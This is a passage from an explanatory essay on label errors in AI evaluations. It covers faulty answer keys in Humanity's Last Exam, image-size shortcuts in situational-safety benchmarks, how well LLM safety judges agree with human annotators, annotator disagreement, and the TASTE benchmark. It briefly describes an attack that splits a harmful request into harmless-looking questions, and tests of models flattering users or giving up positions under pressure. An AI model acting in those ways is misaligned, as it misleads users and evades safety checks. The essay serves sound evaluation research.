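According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the exam's makers later ran their own check and found an error rate of 18% in a health-focused subset, or 25% under another way of counting expert disagreement.

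FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those where the repair changed the question or the answer.

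If the 10-point overall gain came entirely from the repaired questions, where scores rose 38 points, then about 26% of the exam had a fault that could affect a score. The same calculation for the six other models gives between 24% and 29%. All seven models kept their order, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The corrections may slightly inflate the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections, and experts made the final decision. An incorrect answer in the key would have been less likely to be noticed if the models agreed with it.

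Careful labelling can offset the effect of a filter. LLMBar, another source of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, kept only pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. Even so, Land and Bikel strongly flagged only 4.0% to 6.7% of them, depending on the subset, compared with 17.8% of the judge-rated pairs from MT-Bench.

### Safety labels that image size can predict

A label can be correct and still fail to measure what the evaluator wants to know. Situational-safety benchmarks test whether a multimodal model, which takes pictures as well as text, recognizes when the scene makes a request dangerous. For example, a request for camera settings to photograph moving trains is harmless from someone above a rail yard but dangerous from someone standing on the track. Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six such benchmarks in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*.

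The chat section of MSSBench has 600 pairs, each with one request, a safe picture and an unsafe picture. Labeling a picture unsafe if its longest side is over 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the labels right. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. The rule works because the benchmark's builders took the safe pictures from COCO, a standard photo collection, and the unsafe ones from the web, where they tended to be larger. The rule scored 50%, the same as guessing, on 88 pairs that Barrios and Barrios selected to remove this size difference.

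The tested models showed little sign of using this shortcut. The two open models that ranked the scenes best did almost as well when every picture had the same dimensions. Five of the commercial models showed no clear drop on the cases where size predicts the wrong label. Still, a score of 82% on the original test can't show that a model understands danger, because a rule that ignores the scene can do equally well.

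HoliSafe has a different shortcut. The safe and unsafe versions of a case share one picture, so only the request differs. Seven of the fourteen open models ranked the cases better without the picture. A high score on HoliSafe is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

Barrios and Barrios also found that most models are better at ranking scenes by danger than at labelling them safe or unsafe. In 88.0% of the MSSBench chat pairs, the small open model Qwen3.5-2B gave the dangerous picture a higher probability of being unsafe than the safe one. But it labelled only 69.8% of individual pictures correctly. In the train example, it gave the rail yard an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the track 26.9%, so it labelled both safe because both were below 50%. When asked the question directly, it gave advice on camera settings and didn't mention the track.

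Randomly swapped labels can't explain such a gap, though other kinds of wrong labels could. Swapping the two labels of a pair reverses its contribution to the gap. If a random share ε of the pairs have swapped labels, the expected gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and the gap between two models' scores shrinks in the same way. With 5% of pairs swapped, a measured gap of 18.2 points would imply a true gap of about 20.2.

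This argument assumes that the errors are unrelated to the model's scores. Errors concentrated in particular kinds of scene could widen the gap, and one small check gives some reason for concern. An annotator who couldn't see the labels reviewed 20 situations that MSSBench labels unsafe in its "offensive" category and found danger in only 4. Twenty cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the category accounts for 134 of the 600 pairs.

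For Qwen3.5-2B, about half of the gap, 9.0 points, remains even if the evaluator replaces the 50% threshold with the best possible one. Because some labels in the offensive category are doubtful, Barrios and Barrios repeated this part of the analysis without that category. The remainder was then 9.1 points, so those doubtful labels don't explain it. The annotator did not check the labels in the other 466 pairs.

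## Automated judges as a source of label error in safety tests

Researchers can correct the labels in a fixed benchmark once, but an LLM judge labels new responses in every safety test. The evaluator therefore has to check the judge itself, like any other measuring instrument.

The usual way to check an automated judge is to have people label a sample of responses and count how often the judge's labels match theirs. People make mistakes too, so this count reflects their errors as well as the judge's.

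### How human errors distort a judge's score

The earlier formula for measured accuracy applies here, with the judge in place of the model:

agreement = judge's true accuracy + e(2k − 1)

Here e is the share of human labels that are wrong, and k is the share of those wrong labels that the judge repeats.

Suppose annotators mislabel 100 of 1,000 responses. An automated judge labels 950 correctly, and its 50 mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so it repeats 5 of their errors. It disagrees with the annotators on the other 95 responses they mislabeled and on the 45 that only it mislabeled. Agreement is therefore 86%, which understates the judge's 95% accuracy by 9 percentage points.

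Judge K is right on only 900 of the 1,000 responses, but the annotators also made 80 of its 100 mistakes, perhaps because both overlooked harms described in technical language. K disagrees with the annotators on just 40 responses, an agreement rate of 96%, so an evaluator who picks the judge with the higher agreement will pick K, the less accurate one.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. The judge matched the human label on 234, missed 26 that the experts had called unsafe, and flagged 10 that they had called safe. The paper concludes that the true rate of successful attacks is probably higher than the measured one. This conclusion assumes the experts were right about the 26, although they didn't always agree with each other.

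The conclusion also depends on how common unsafe responses are. The paper gives a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply about 195 unsafe and 75 safe responses, so r1 and r0 are both about 13%. A judge with equal error rates understates the unsafe rate only when that rate is above 50%. The rate was about 72% in this sample, so the judge understated it, but the same judge would overstate the rate for a model that gives unsafe responses less than half the time.

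### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict, and it is almost automatically high when nearly all responses are safe. Suppose an annotator and a judge each flag 30 of 1,000 responses as unsafe, but only 5 of the same ones. They agree on those 5 and on 945 safe responses, so raw agreement is 95%, although the judge missed 25 of the annotator's 30. A program that called every response safe would agree with the annotator on 97%.

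Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, Pe is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.942, so κ is only 0.14.

κ changes with the share of unsafe responses even if the judge doesn't. The table takes a judge with an r0 of 2% and an r1 of 10% and compares it with perfect labels:

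| True unsafe rate | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.08 |

As unsafe responses become rarer, raw agreement rises and κ falls sharply. The low κ is a valid sign that most flags are now false alarms, but it doesn't mean the judge has become less accurate on safe or unsafe responses.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared an automated judge's verdicts with those of two annotators on 100 examples. The judge agreed with them on 95% and 96% of the examples, with a κ of 0.90 and 0.92 respectively. The sample included examples from both verdicts, which keeps chance agreement low.

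*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges' verdicts changed when they saw the same responses in six languages. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to κ that allows any number of raters. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, the model Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because when it gave its rarer verdict in one language, it hardly ever did so in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched only 80.04% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.58, so which judge looks more consistent depends on the statistic used.

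Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a group of raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each response, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If five of seven judges flag a response, 11 of the 21 pairs agree.

### Disagreement between judges

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran seven safety judges on 563,216 pairs of prompts and responses to create training labels for a smaller classifier. Agreement among the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.232.

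StrongReject mainly checks whether a response complies with the request, while the LlamaGuard classifiers check for a list of harm categories, and their labels differed systematically. StrongReject and Claude Judge had a κ of only 0.033, although both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The SorryBench and AILuminate judges had a κ of 0.668, even though they ran on models from different companies. In these two comparisons, the judges' instructions seem to have affected agreement more than the underlying model did.

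On a separate test set of 42,899 responses, LlamaGuard 4 flagged 3.5% as harmful and StrongReject flagged 25.1%, so they must disagree on at least 21.6%. If both are meant to measure the same thing, one is wrong whenever they disagree, so at least one has an error rate of 10.8% or more. The test set doesn't show which one, because its "ground-truth" labels describe the prompts and nobody labelled the responses.

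Jeon and colleagues combined the verdicts by majority vote. They also made a cleaner training set by keeping only responses flagged by either no judges or at least five. This removed 45.4% of the data and raised κ to about 0.81. But keeping the responses judges agree on is bound to raise κ, so the increase is not evidence that the remaining labels are correct.

Judges can also agree on the wrong answer, and a majority vote can't remove errors that most of them share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses to adversarial attacks. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong.

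The low overall accuracy is less informative because the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and the researchers then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless responses.

Some automated judges can rate a response as ambiguous instead of safe or harmful. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models on safety benchmarks designed for larger ones. Judges gave harmful responses a score of 0, safe responses 1 and ambiguous responses, which could include meaningless text, 0.5. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o gave a score of 0.5 to 55% of the responses from 16 of the models.

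When many verdicts are ambiguous, the ranking of models depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose model E gives 40% safe, 10% harmful and 50% ambiguous responses, while model F gives 60% safe, 30% harmful and 10% ambiguous ones. If safe responses score 1, ambiguous ones 0.5 and harmful ones 0, both models average 0.65. Counting ambiguous responses as safe puts E ahead by 90% to 70%, and counting them as harmful puts F ahead by 60% to 40%.

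Shaik and colleagues tried six ways of handling ambiguous verdicts. Across these methods, a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench, but by only 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests, where 6% of verdicts were ambiguous.

Llama 3.1 405B also judged the same 6,400 HarmBench responses. It agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of them, and their weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.56. The judges directly contradicted each other on only 263 responses, but in 261 of these Llama chose "harmful" and GPT-4o chose "safe".

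"Ambiguous" is an accurate label for meaningless text, so many of these verdicts may not be label errors. But averaging them in as half safe distorts the score. Models trained to follow instructions received fewer ambiguous verdicts, so the score partly measures how well a model writes.

### Agreement between judges and people

More specific instructions can bring judges' labels closer to human labels. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagSafe, a safety benchmark with a separate rubric for every prompt. A language model writes each rubric, which has 4.5 safety items on average. Each item names one harm the response might do and lists exemptions, such as an explicit refusal. The judge answers yes or no to each item, and the response counts as unsafe if any item applies without an exemption. For the sleeping-tablet question, an item might ask whether the response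 encourages the person to exceed the prescribed dose.

Three experts labelled 236 responses without seeing the rubrics. The model Hy3 matched the experts' majority label on 225 responses (95.34%) when given the rubrics and on 206 (87.29%) when given a generic safety prompt. Agreement ranged from 69% to 87% across all methods without rubrics, including specialised classifiers. Rubrics also raised agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 81% to 89%, and for Qwen3.5-9B, from 85% to 90%. Hy3 wrote the rubrics, which may explain part of its lead over the other two models.

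The experts were unanimous on 97.88% of the responses before discussing them, so disputed human labels can explain few of the 30 mismatches under the generic prompt. The rubrics raised the judges' agreement with experts who had never seen the rubrics. They also raised κ between pairs of judges from 0.53–0.80 to 0.83–0.86, though that would be weak evidence by itself, because judges that share a faulty rubric could make the same mistakes.

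*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for subtler behaviour, such as flattering users or claiming to have had human experiences. Six annotators, working in pairs, labelled 90 responses. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (κ 0.71), while annotators agreed with their partners 88.9% of the time (κ 0.76). The 0.05 gap in κ is small compared with the variation among the three human pairs, whose κ ranged from 0.63 to 0.93.

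A second check on 180 responses was less favourable, with a κ of 0.65 between the judge and the annotators and 0.73 among the annotators. On flattery, the judge agreed with annotators 70% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time. On invented personal information, the judge reached 97.5% and the annotators 95%. Each behaviour had only 20 responses, so these percentages are rough, but two other judges also did badly on flattery, each agreeing with annotators 65% of the time.

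| Study | Raters compared | Responses | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Seven judges | 563,216 | | 0.23 |
| Shaik and colleagues, HarmBench | Two judges, three possible verdicts | 6,400 | 75% | 0.56 |
| Li and colleagues | Judge and majority of three experts | 236 | 95.3% | |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | Judge and individual annotators | 90 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
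| Huang and colleagues, second check | Judge and individual annotators | 180 | 82.2% | 0.65 |

These figures can't be ranked because the studies compare different raters on different material. The rubric clearly matters, as DiagSafe and the two judges running on Claude Haiku 4.5 show. The share of unsafe responses also affects κ and may partly explain the low figure for the seven judges.

An automated judge's accuracy also depends heavily on whether the answer is visible in the text. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority verdict of three judges with a consensus of clinicians, on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement (κ) was 0.97 for "No Referral", which can be checked by looking for a referral in the response, and 0.34 for "Embellishes", which takes interpretation.

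Responses to some attacks are also harder to judge. The seven judges agreed least (κ = 0.095) on responses to attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and then asked the model to combine the answers.

### Whether a judge can replace human annotators

Researchers often justify using a judge by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) makes this case from 80 examples, on which κ between judges and humans was 0.71 for the models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final responses. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge "human-like" if its κ is within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801.

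A judge's agreement with experts is often not comparable to the experts' agreement with each other. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), a judge matched the majority vote of three experts on 90% of 100 responses, while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. The paper concludes that the judge is reliable. But a majority vote usually contains fewer errors than one expert's labels, so it is easier to match.

If each expert is right 90% of the time and they err independently, two of them will agree on 82% of responses (0.9² + 0.1²), which is the observed rate. The majority vote of three such experts is right 97.2% of the time, and a fourth expert of the same quality would match it on 87.8% of responses. That reduces the judge's lead from 8 points to about 2, and 87.8% is well within the paper's 95% interval of 83% to 95%.

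*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison on three software-engineering benchmarks by scoring each human rater against the median of the others. The automated judges that had done best in the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed to beat people at judging the content of code summaries on which the raters disagreed. A human rater whose scores were not used to select those summaries showed the same apparent advantage, because choosing items on which certain raters disagree lowers the agreement among those raters. The tasks did not involve safety, but the same bias can arise in any test that selects items this way.

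*Chain of Risk* and *EUDAIMONIA* avoid the majority-vote problem by comparing the judge with individual annotators. But a judge can agree with annotators as often as they agree with each other and still be less accurate. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and any two agree on 82% of responses, a judge that is right only 80% of the time will also agree with each annotator on 82% if it repeats 60% of that annotator's errors.

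When human annotators agree poorly with each other, a judge that agrees with them equally well is even weaker evidence that its labels are correct. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models give up their position under pressure. Two annotators had a κ of 0.395 on 30 shared items, and the judge's κ with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases rather than a systematic fault in the judge. That may be right, but a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes could produce the same figures.

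A small sample can also hide a real difference, as the second *EUDAIMONIA* check suggests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore requires positive evidence that the judge can replace human annotators. It compares the judge with each annotator in turn, allows the judge a margin because it is cheaper, and accepts it as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

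*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to datasets in which different people label different items. The test draws several human labels for each item (three in the main illustration) and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the data show that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a set margin. Across 20 datasets, not all about safety, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35.3%). With the best of five prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though choosing prompts by their results probably inflates that figure.

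Passing this test shows that a judge can take one place in a group of annotators. Evaluators usually want it to replace the whole group, which is harder to justify. Three independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time produce a majority vote that is right 97.2% of the time. Running one judge of the same quality three times improves little on 90% if it repeats its mistakes. The choice of annotators matters too, since a judge may agree more with crowdworkers than with experts.

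To compare models fairly, a judge must also treat them alike. Huang and colleagues had judges from three companies score the same responses and found that the rankings barely changed, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96. The violation rates varied more. Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.5% of the requirements with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 41.2% with GPT-5.4, and its gap to GPT-5.5 grew from 0.9 points to 6.5. Huang and colleagues had refined the rubrics using Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, and they estimate that any bias towards its own family is at most a few points. The broad ranking therefore looks dependable, but if a release rule required a violation rate below 30%, whether Claude Opus 5.5 passed would depend on the judge.

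Small validation samples are least informative about rare failures, where false alarms matter most. If the judge flags none of the 40 safe responses in a sample, its false-alarm rate, r0, could still be as high as 7%. That estimate is too imprecise to correct a measured failure rate for the judge's errors. To show with 95% confidence that r0 is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 safe responses with no false alarms.

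## When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree on the labels used to check a judge. Whether one of those labels is an error depends on why the annotators disagree.

### Four sources of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement in safety labelling: slips, unclear instructions and different values. The sleeping-tablet question suggests a fourth, which is text that leaves out an important fact. In the table, two annotators label a response that tells the person they can take a second tablet.

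| Source | Why the two annotators differ | Is there a single truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One of them overlooks the mention of wine | Yes, and a careful second reading finds it |
| Unclear instructions | The policy bans "unsafe medical advice" without saying whether a yes with a warning counts | Only once the developer decides what the policy means |
| Ambiguous case | The person doesn't mention alcohol, and only one annotator assumes they have been drinking | Yes, but the text doesn't contain it, so the best label is a probability |
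| Different values | They agree on the risk but not on whether an adult should be free to take it | No, only a share of people who hold each view |

The causes of disagreement can overlap. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. But when the question is only whether a response breaks a written policy, an annotator who dislikes the policy should still apply it, and a label that reflects their own values instead is a mistake.

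### What a majority label discards

When annotators disagree, researchers usually record the majority label, the verdict that most annotators gave. The vote share is the fraction of annotators who gave a particular verdict, here "unsafe". The population vote share is the fraction who would give that verdict if everyone in some stated population labelled the response. A vote share estimates the population vote share, much as an opinion poll estimates an election result.

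Suppose 60% of doctors would call a response unsafe and 40% would call it safe. The majority label is "unsafe", the same as if 99% had called it unsafe. In a panel of only five doctors, the majority will say "safe" about 32% of the time by chance. With 123 doctors that falls to about 1%, so a larger panel gives a more stable label, but that label still doesn't show that 40% of doctors disagree.

The majority label also rewards false certainty. A model that gives the response a 60% probability of being unsafe has a Brier score of 0.16 against the majority label, while one that gives 100% has a perfect score of 0. Scoring against the verdict of a randomly chosen doctor instead gives expected scores of 0.24 and 0.40, so the 60% forecast does better.

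Majority labels can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model G gives 100 responses, and 40% of annotators call each one unsafe. Model H gives 30 responses that every annotator calls unsafe and 70 that every annotator calls safe. The unsafe rate by majority label is 0% for G and 30% for H, but averaging the vote shares raises G's rate to 40% and leaves H's at 30%. If the votes against G are mistakes, the majority label is right and G is the safer model. If they come from people who know of a danger that the others overlook, G may be much less safe than its 0% rate suggests.

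### Inferring annotators' rules from their labels

To choose between those explanations, an evaluator has to know why people voted as they did. Asking them is expensive, and people often explain their own decisions poorly. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels.

Oesterling and colleagues first measured how often language models disagree when they act as annotators. Five models labelled responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances, all taken from a widely used safety dataset called BeaverTails. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines, so unclear instructions probably explain part of the disagreement. The researchers add that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people disagree as often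 as models do, and that the rate for one subject area holds for the whole dataset.

Their method starts with a list of concepts that matter for safety, such as "ammunition". For BeaverTails, GPT-4o proposed the candidates, and merging similar ones left 483. A program then marks which concepts appear in each text and fits a small set of rules to each annotator's labels. The rules count a text as safe unless its concepts give enough evidence of harm. Comparing two annotators' rules shows where their standards seem to differ.

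In a test with known answers, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. It is less precise on ordinary labels, where the fitted rules failed to reproduce 17% to 29% of the language models' BeaverTails labels. That error rate is at least as large as most of the disagreements the rules are supposed to explain, so a difference between two sets of rules needs checking against the actual responses.

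Oesterling and colleagues did such checks on DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023 to study how different people judge the safety of chatbots. They used a part in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. DICES also records the annotators' age, gender, education and ethnicity, and a reference label from safety experts for each conversation. With 123 votes, the vote share on a conversation that splits annotators 60/40 is accurate to within about 9 percentage points. Most safety datasets have too few votes per item to estimate a vote share.

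Annotators were asked to judge the chatbot's response, but some mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the response was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled those responses safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them, so the annotators' objections may have been reasonable.

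Some differences followed demographic lines. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, most annotators with a college education labelled the conversation unsafe, while most with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that education caused the difference. Their method compares the majority label of each group, so two groups would appear to clash over values even if 51% of one and 49% of the other chose "unsafe".

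For most demographic groups, the researchers found responses that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn about those objections. They suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a response is flagged if it breaks either set. Because the rules describe only what makes a response unsafe, adding more can only make the standard stricter, which would not help a minority who think the chatbot refuses too much.

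### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

The choice of annotator pool can change the labels even if nobody looks at demographics. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group don't vary.

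With two annotators per pool, a split leaves no majority, so the result depends on how the researcher resolves it. If a split counts as a tie, the experts and the crowd name opposite winners on 2.5% of all items. Jha ranked the models with a different rule, under which a split goes to response A if either annotator chose it and otherwise to response B. Under that rule, the pools name opposite winners on 29.8% of items. Jha therefore based the main result on the 2,885 items where the two annotators within each pool agreed. The pools still gave different labels on 23.6% of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one pool chose a tie and the other a winner.

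A second dataset gave similar results. On 246 items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors all agreed with one another, and so did the experts they recruited, but the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of the items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

These figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, because two pairs of people from the same pool would also differ sometimes. Suppose that on every item 60% of a single pool prefers A, 30% prefers B and 10% sees a tie. Two people from that pool disagree 54% of the time, close to the rate for Jha's experts. When two pairs from the pool are each unanimous, their labels still differ 35% of the time. Real items vary, and that 35% would be lower if many were easy, but chance could account for much of the 23.6%. Comparing two pairs of experts would show how much of it is due to chance.

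The models' win rates are better evidence of a systematic difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed them by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so by a rough calculation random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The expert and crowd pools therefore probably favour different models, though only slightly.

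### Why the ranking didn't move

The six models nevertheless ranked in the same order under both sets of labels, and so did the six models in MT-Bench. Disagreements on single items mostly cancel out in an average, and the remaining shifts were too small or in the wrong direction to change the order of any two adjacent models.

Jha argues that this was partly luck. Two neighbouring models swap only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their scores, and that difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two of the six models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping. Models more than about 4.3 points apart have less than a 5% chance.

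To see what would happen in a longer ranking, Jha spread K models evenly over the same 20-point range of win rates. If s is the chance that two neighbours swap, the chance of at least one swap is about

1 − (1 − s)^(K − 1)

With ten models the gaps are 2.2 points and s is about 0.195, so the result is 1 − 0.805⁹, or 0.86. With twenty models it is 0.9997. The calculation assumes that the shifts are as large as in MultiPref, follow a bell curve and are independent across models. It also assumes even spacing, which is favourable because models that cluster together swap more easily.

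Jha's check on this estimate provides little evidence about whether 0.86 is accurate, because it compares two different situations. For six evenly spaced models, the formula gives a 28% chance that at least one changes rank. When Jha repeatedly resampled the real items and ranked the models again, at least one model moved in 28% of the samples, and Jha treats the match as support for the formula. But the real models aren't evenly spaced. With their actual gaps, the formula gives roughly 60%, and the closest pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping.

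The general point still holds, since smaller gaps make swaps more likely. But a swap between two models 2 points apart may not matter much, and 0.86 is the chance of at least one such swap anywhere in the ranking. The order of the top two models, or whether a model reaches a pass mark, can be far more stable.

### Judges that lean towards the crowd

Averaging doesn't help when a developer uses the labels one at a time, for instance to check an LLM judge. Jha had three judges rate up to 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair of responses in both orders. On the comparisons where a judge gave consistent answers, all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts:

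| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The 95% intervals exclude zero for all three judges. When Jha included the inconsistent answers, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the interval reached zero for two judges. The lean towards the crowd is therefore plausible but small.

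Why the judges matched the crowdworkers' labels better than the experts' is unknown. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences because developers train models on them, but had no training data to test this. The crowdworkers may also have agreed with each other more than the experts did, which would make their labels easier for any judge to match.

The order of the responses and the format of the answer affected the judges more than the annotator pool did. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items. When only the answer format changed, from a structured record to a single digit, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of 500 items. An evaluator who reports that a judge agrees with people 54% of the time should therefore specify the annotator pool, the order of the responses and the answer format.

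### Judges score higher where people agree

UPHELD, a dataset on conversation quality rather than safety, shows how agreement among annotators affects a judge's score. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to script dialogues and had language models propose the next line at each point. Five annotators then rated how similar the proposed line was to the writer's in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable reply. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average κ between them was 0.33.

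The researchers grouped the items by how many annotators had chosen the most common score, and measured how often a judge gave that score too:

| Annotators who chose the most common score | Agreement among people | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a good measure of how difficult an item is. Difficulty probably explains part of the judge's lower agreement with annotators on disputed items, but its agreement would fall even if those items were no harder for it. When only two of five people chose the most common score, another competent person would often choose a different one, and so would a competent judge. On the unanimous items the target is clear, and the five-point judge still missed it 37% of the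 time, which is better evidence of a faulty judge than its misses on disputed items.

An evaluator can therefore make a judge look better by testing it only on items where people agree. The yes-or-no judge reaches 93% on the unanimous items, but in use it will have to label disputed ones too.

### When experts judge safety research

Some questions are so hard that even specialists rarely agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the only reference was researchers' opinions.

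Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

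To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least 2 points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion matched the labels 77% of the time, which is the paper's estimate of human accuracy.

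The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. How much that means depends on the sampling error. For a model that guesses, the standard error over 92 pairs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points, so guessing would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5 is right at the edge of that range. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance that at least one of them would score 60% is about one half. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 92 pairs reuse just 50 proposals.

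Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and when it could see the questions the proposals answered, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It scored only 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question, apparently because it preferred the proposal that answered more directly, despite instructions not to. But small changes to the test can change which model leads. When the researchers asked the models for their own opinion instead of a prediction of the human's, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

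Seven of the 19 models scored below 50% in the main test. A model that guessed would score below 50% about half the time, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model's judgement is worse than chance. None of the nine models released after Fable 5 scored higher than it did, so being newer didn't bring a model closer to the human estimate.

The human figure is uncertain too. It comes from the 85 pairs on which the other researchers' scores weren't tied, so its margin of error is about 9 points. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without them, 52 pairs remain, and the human estimate falls to about 70% while Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference within the sampling error.

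Readers of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. One of the benchmark's researchers conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is very little time to form a considered opinion.

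It is also unclear what the labels measure. Six of the ten researchers supplied all the labels, and two of those six supplied 71%. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores favoured the proposal labelled worse, so a model could lose points on those pairs for agreeing with most of the experts.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

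| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

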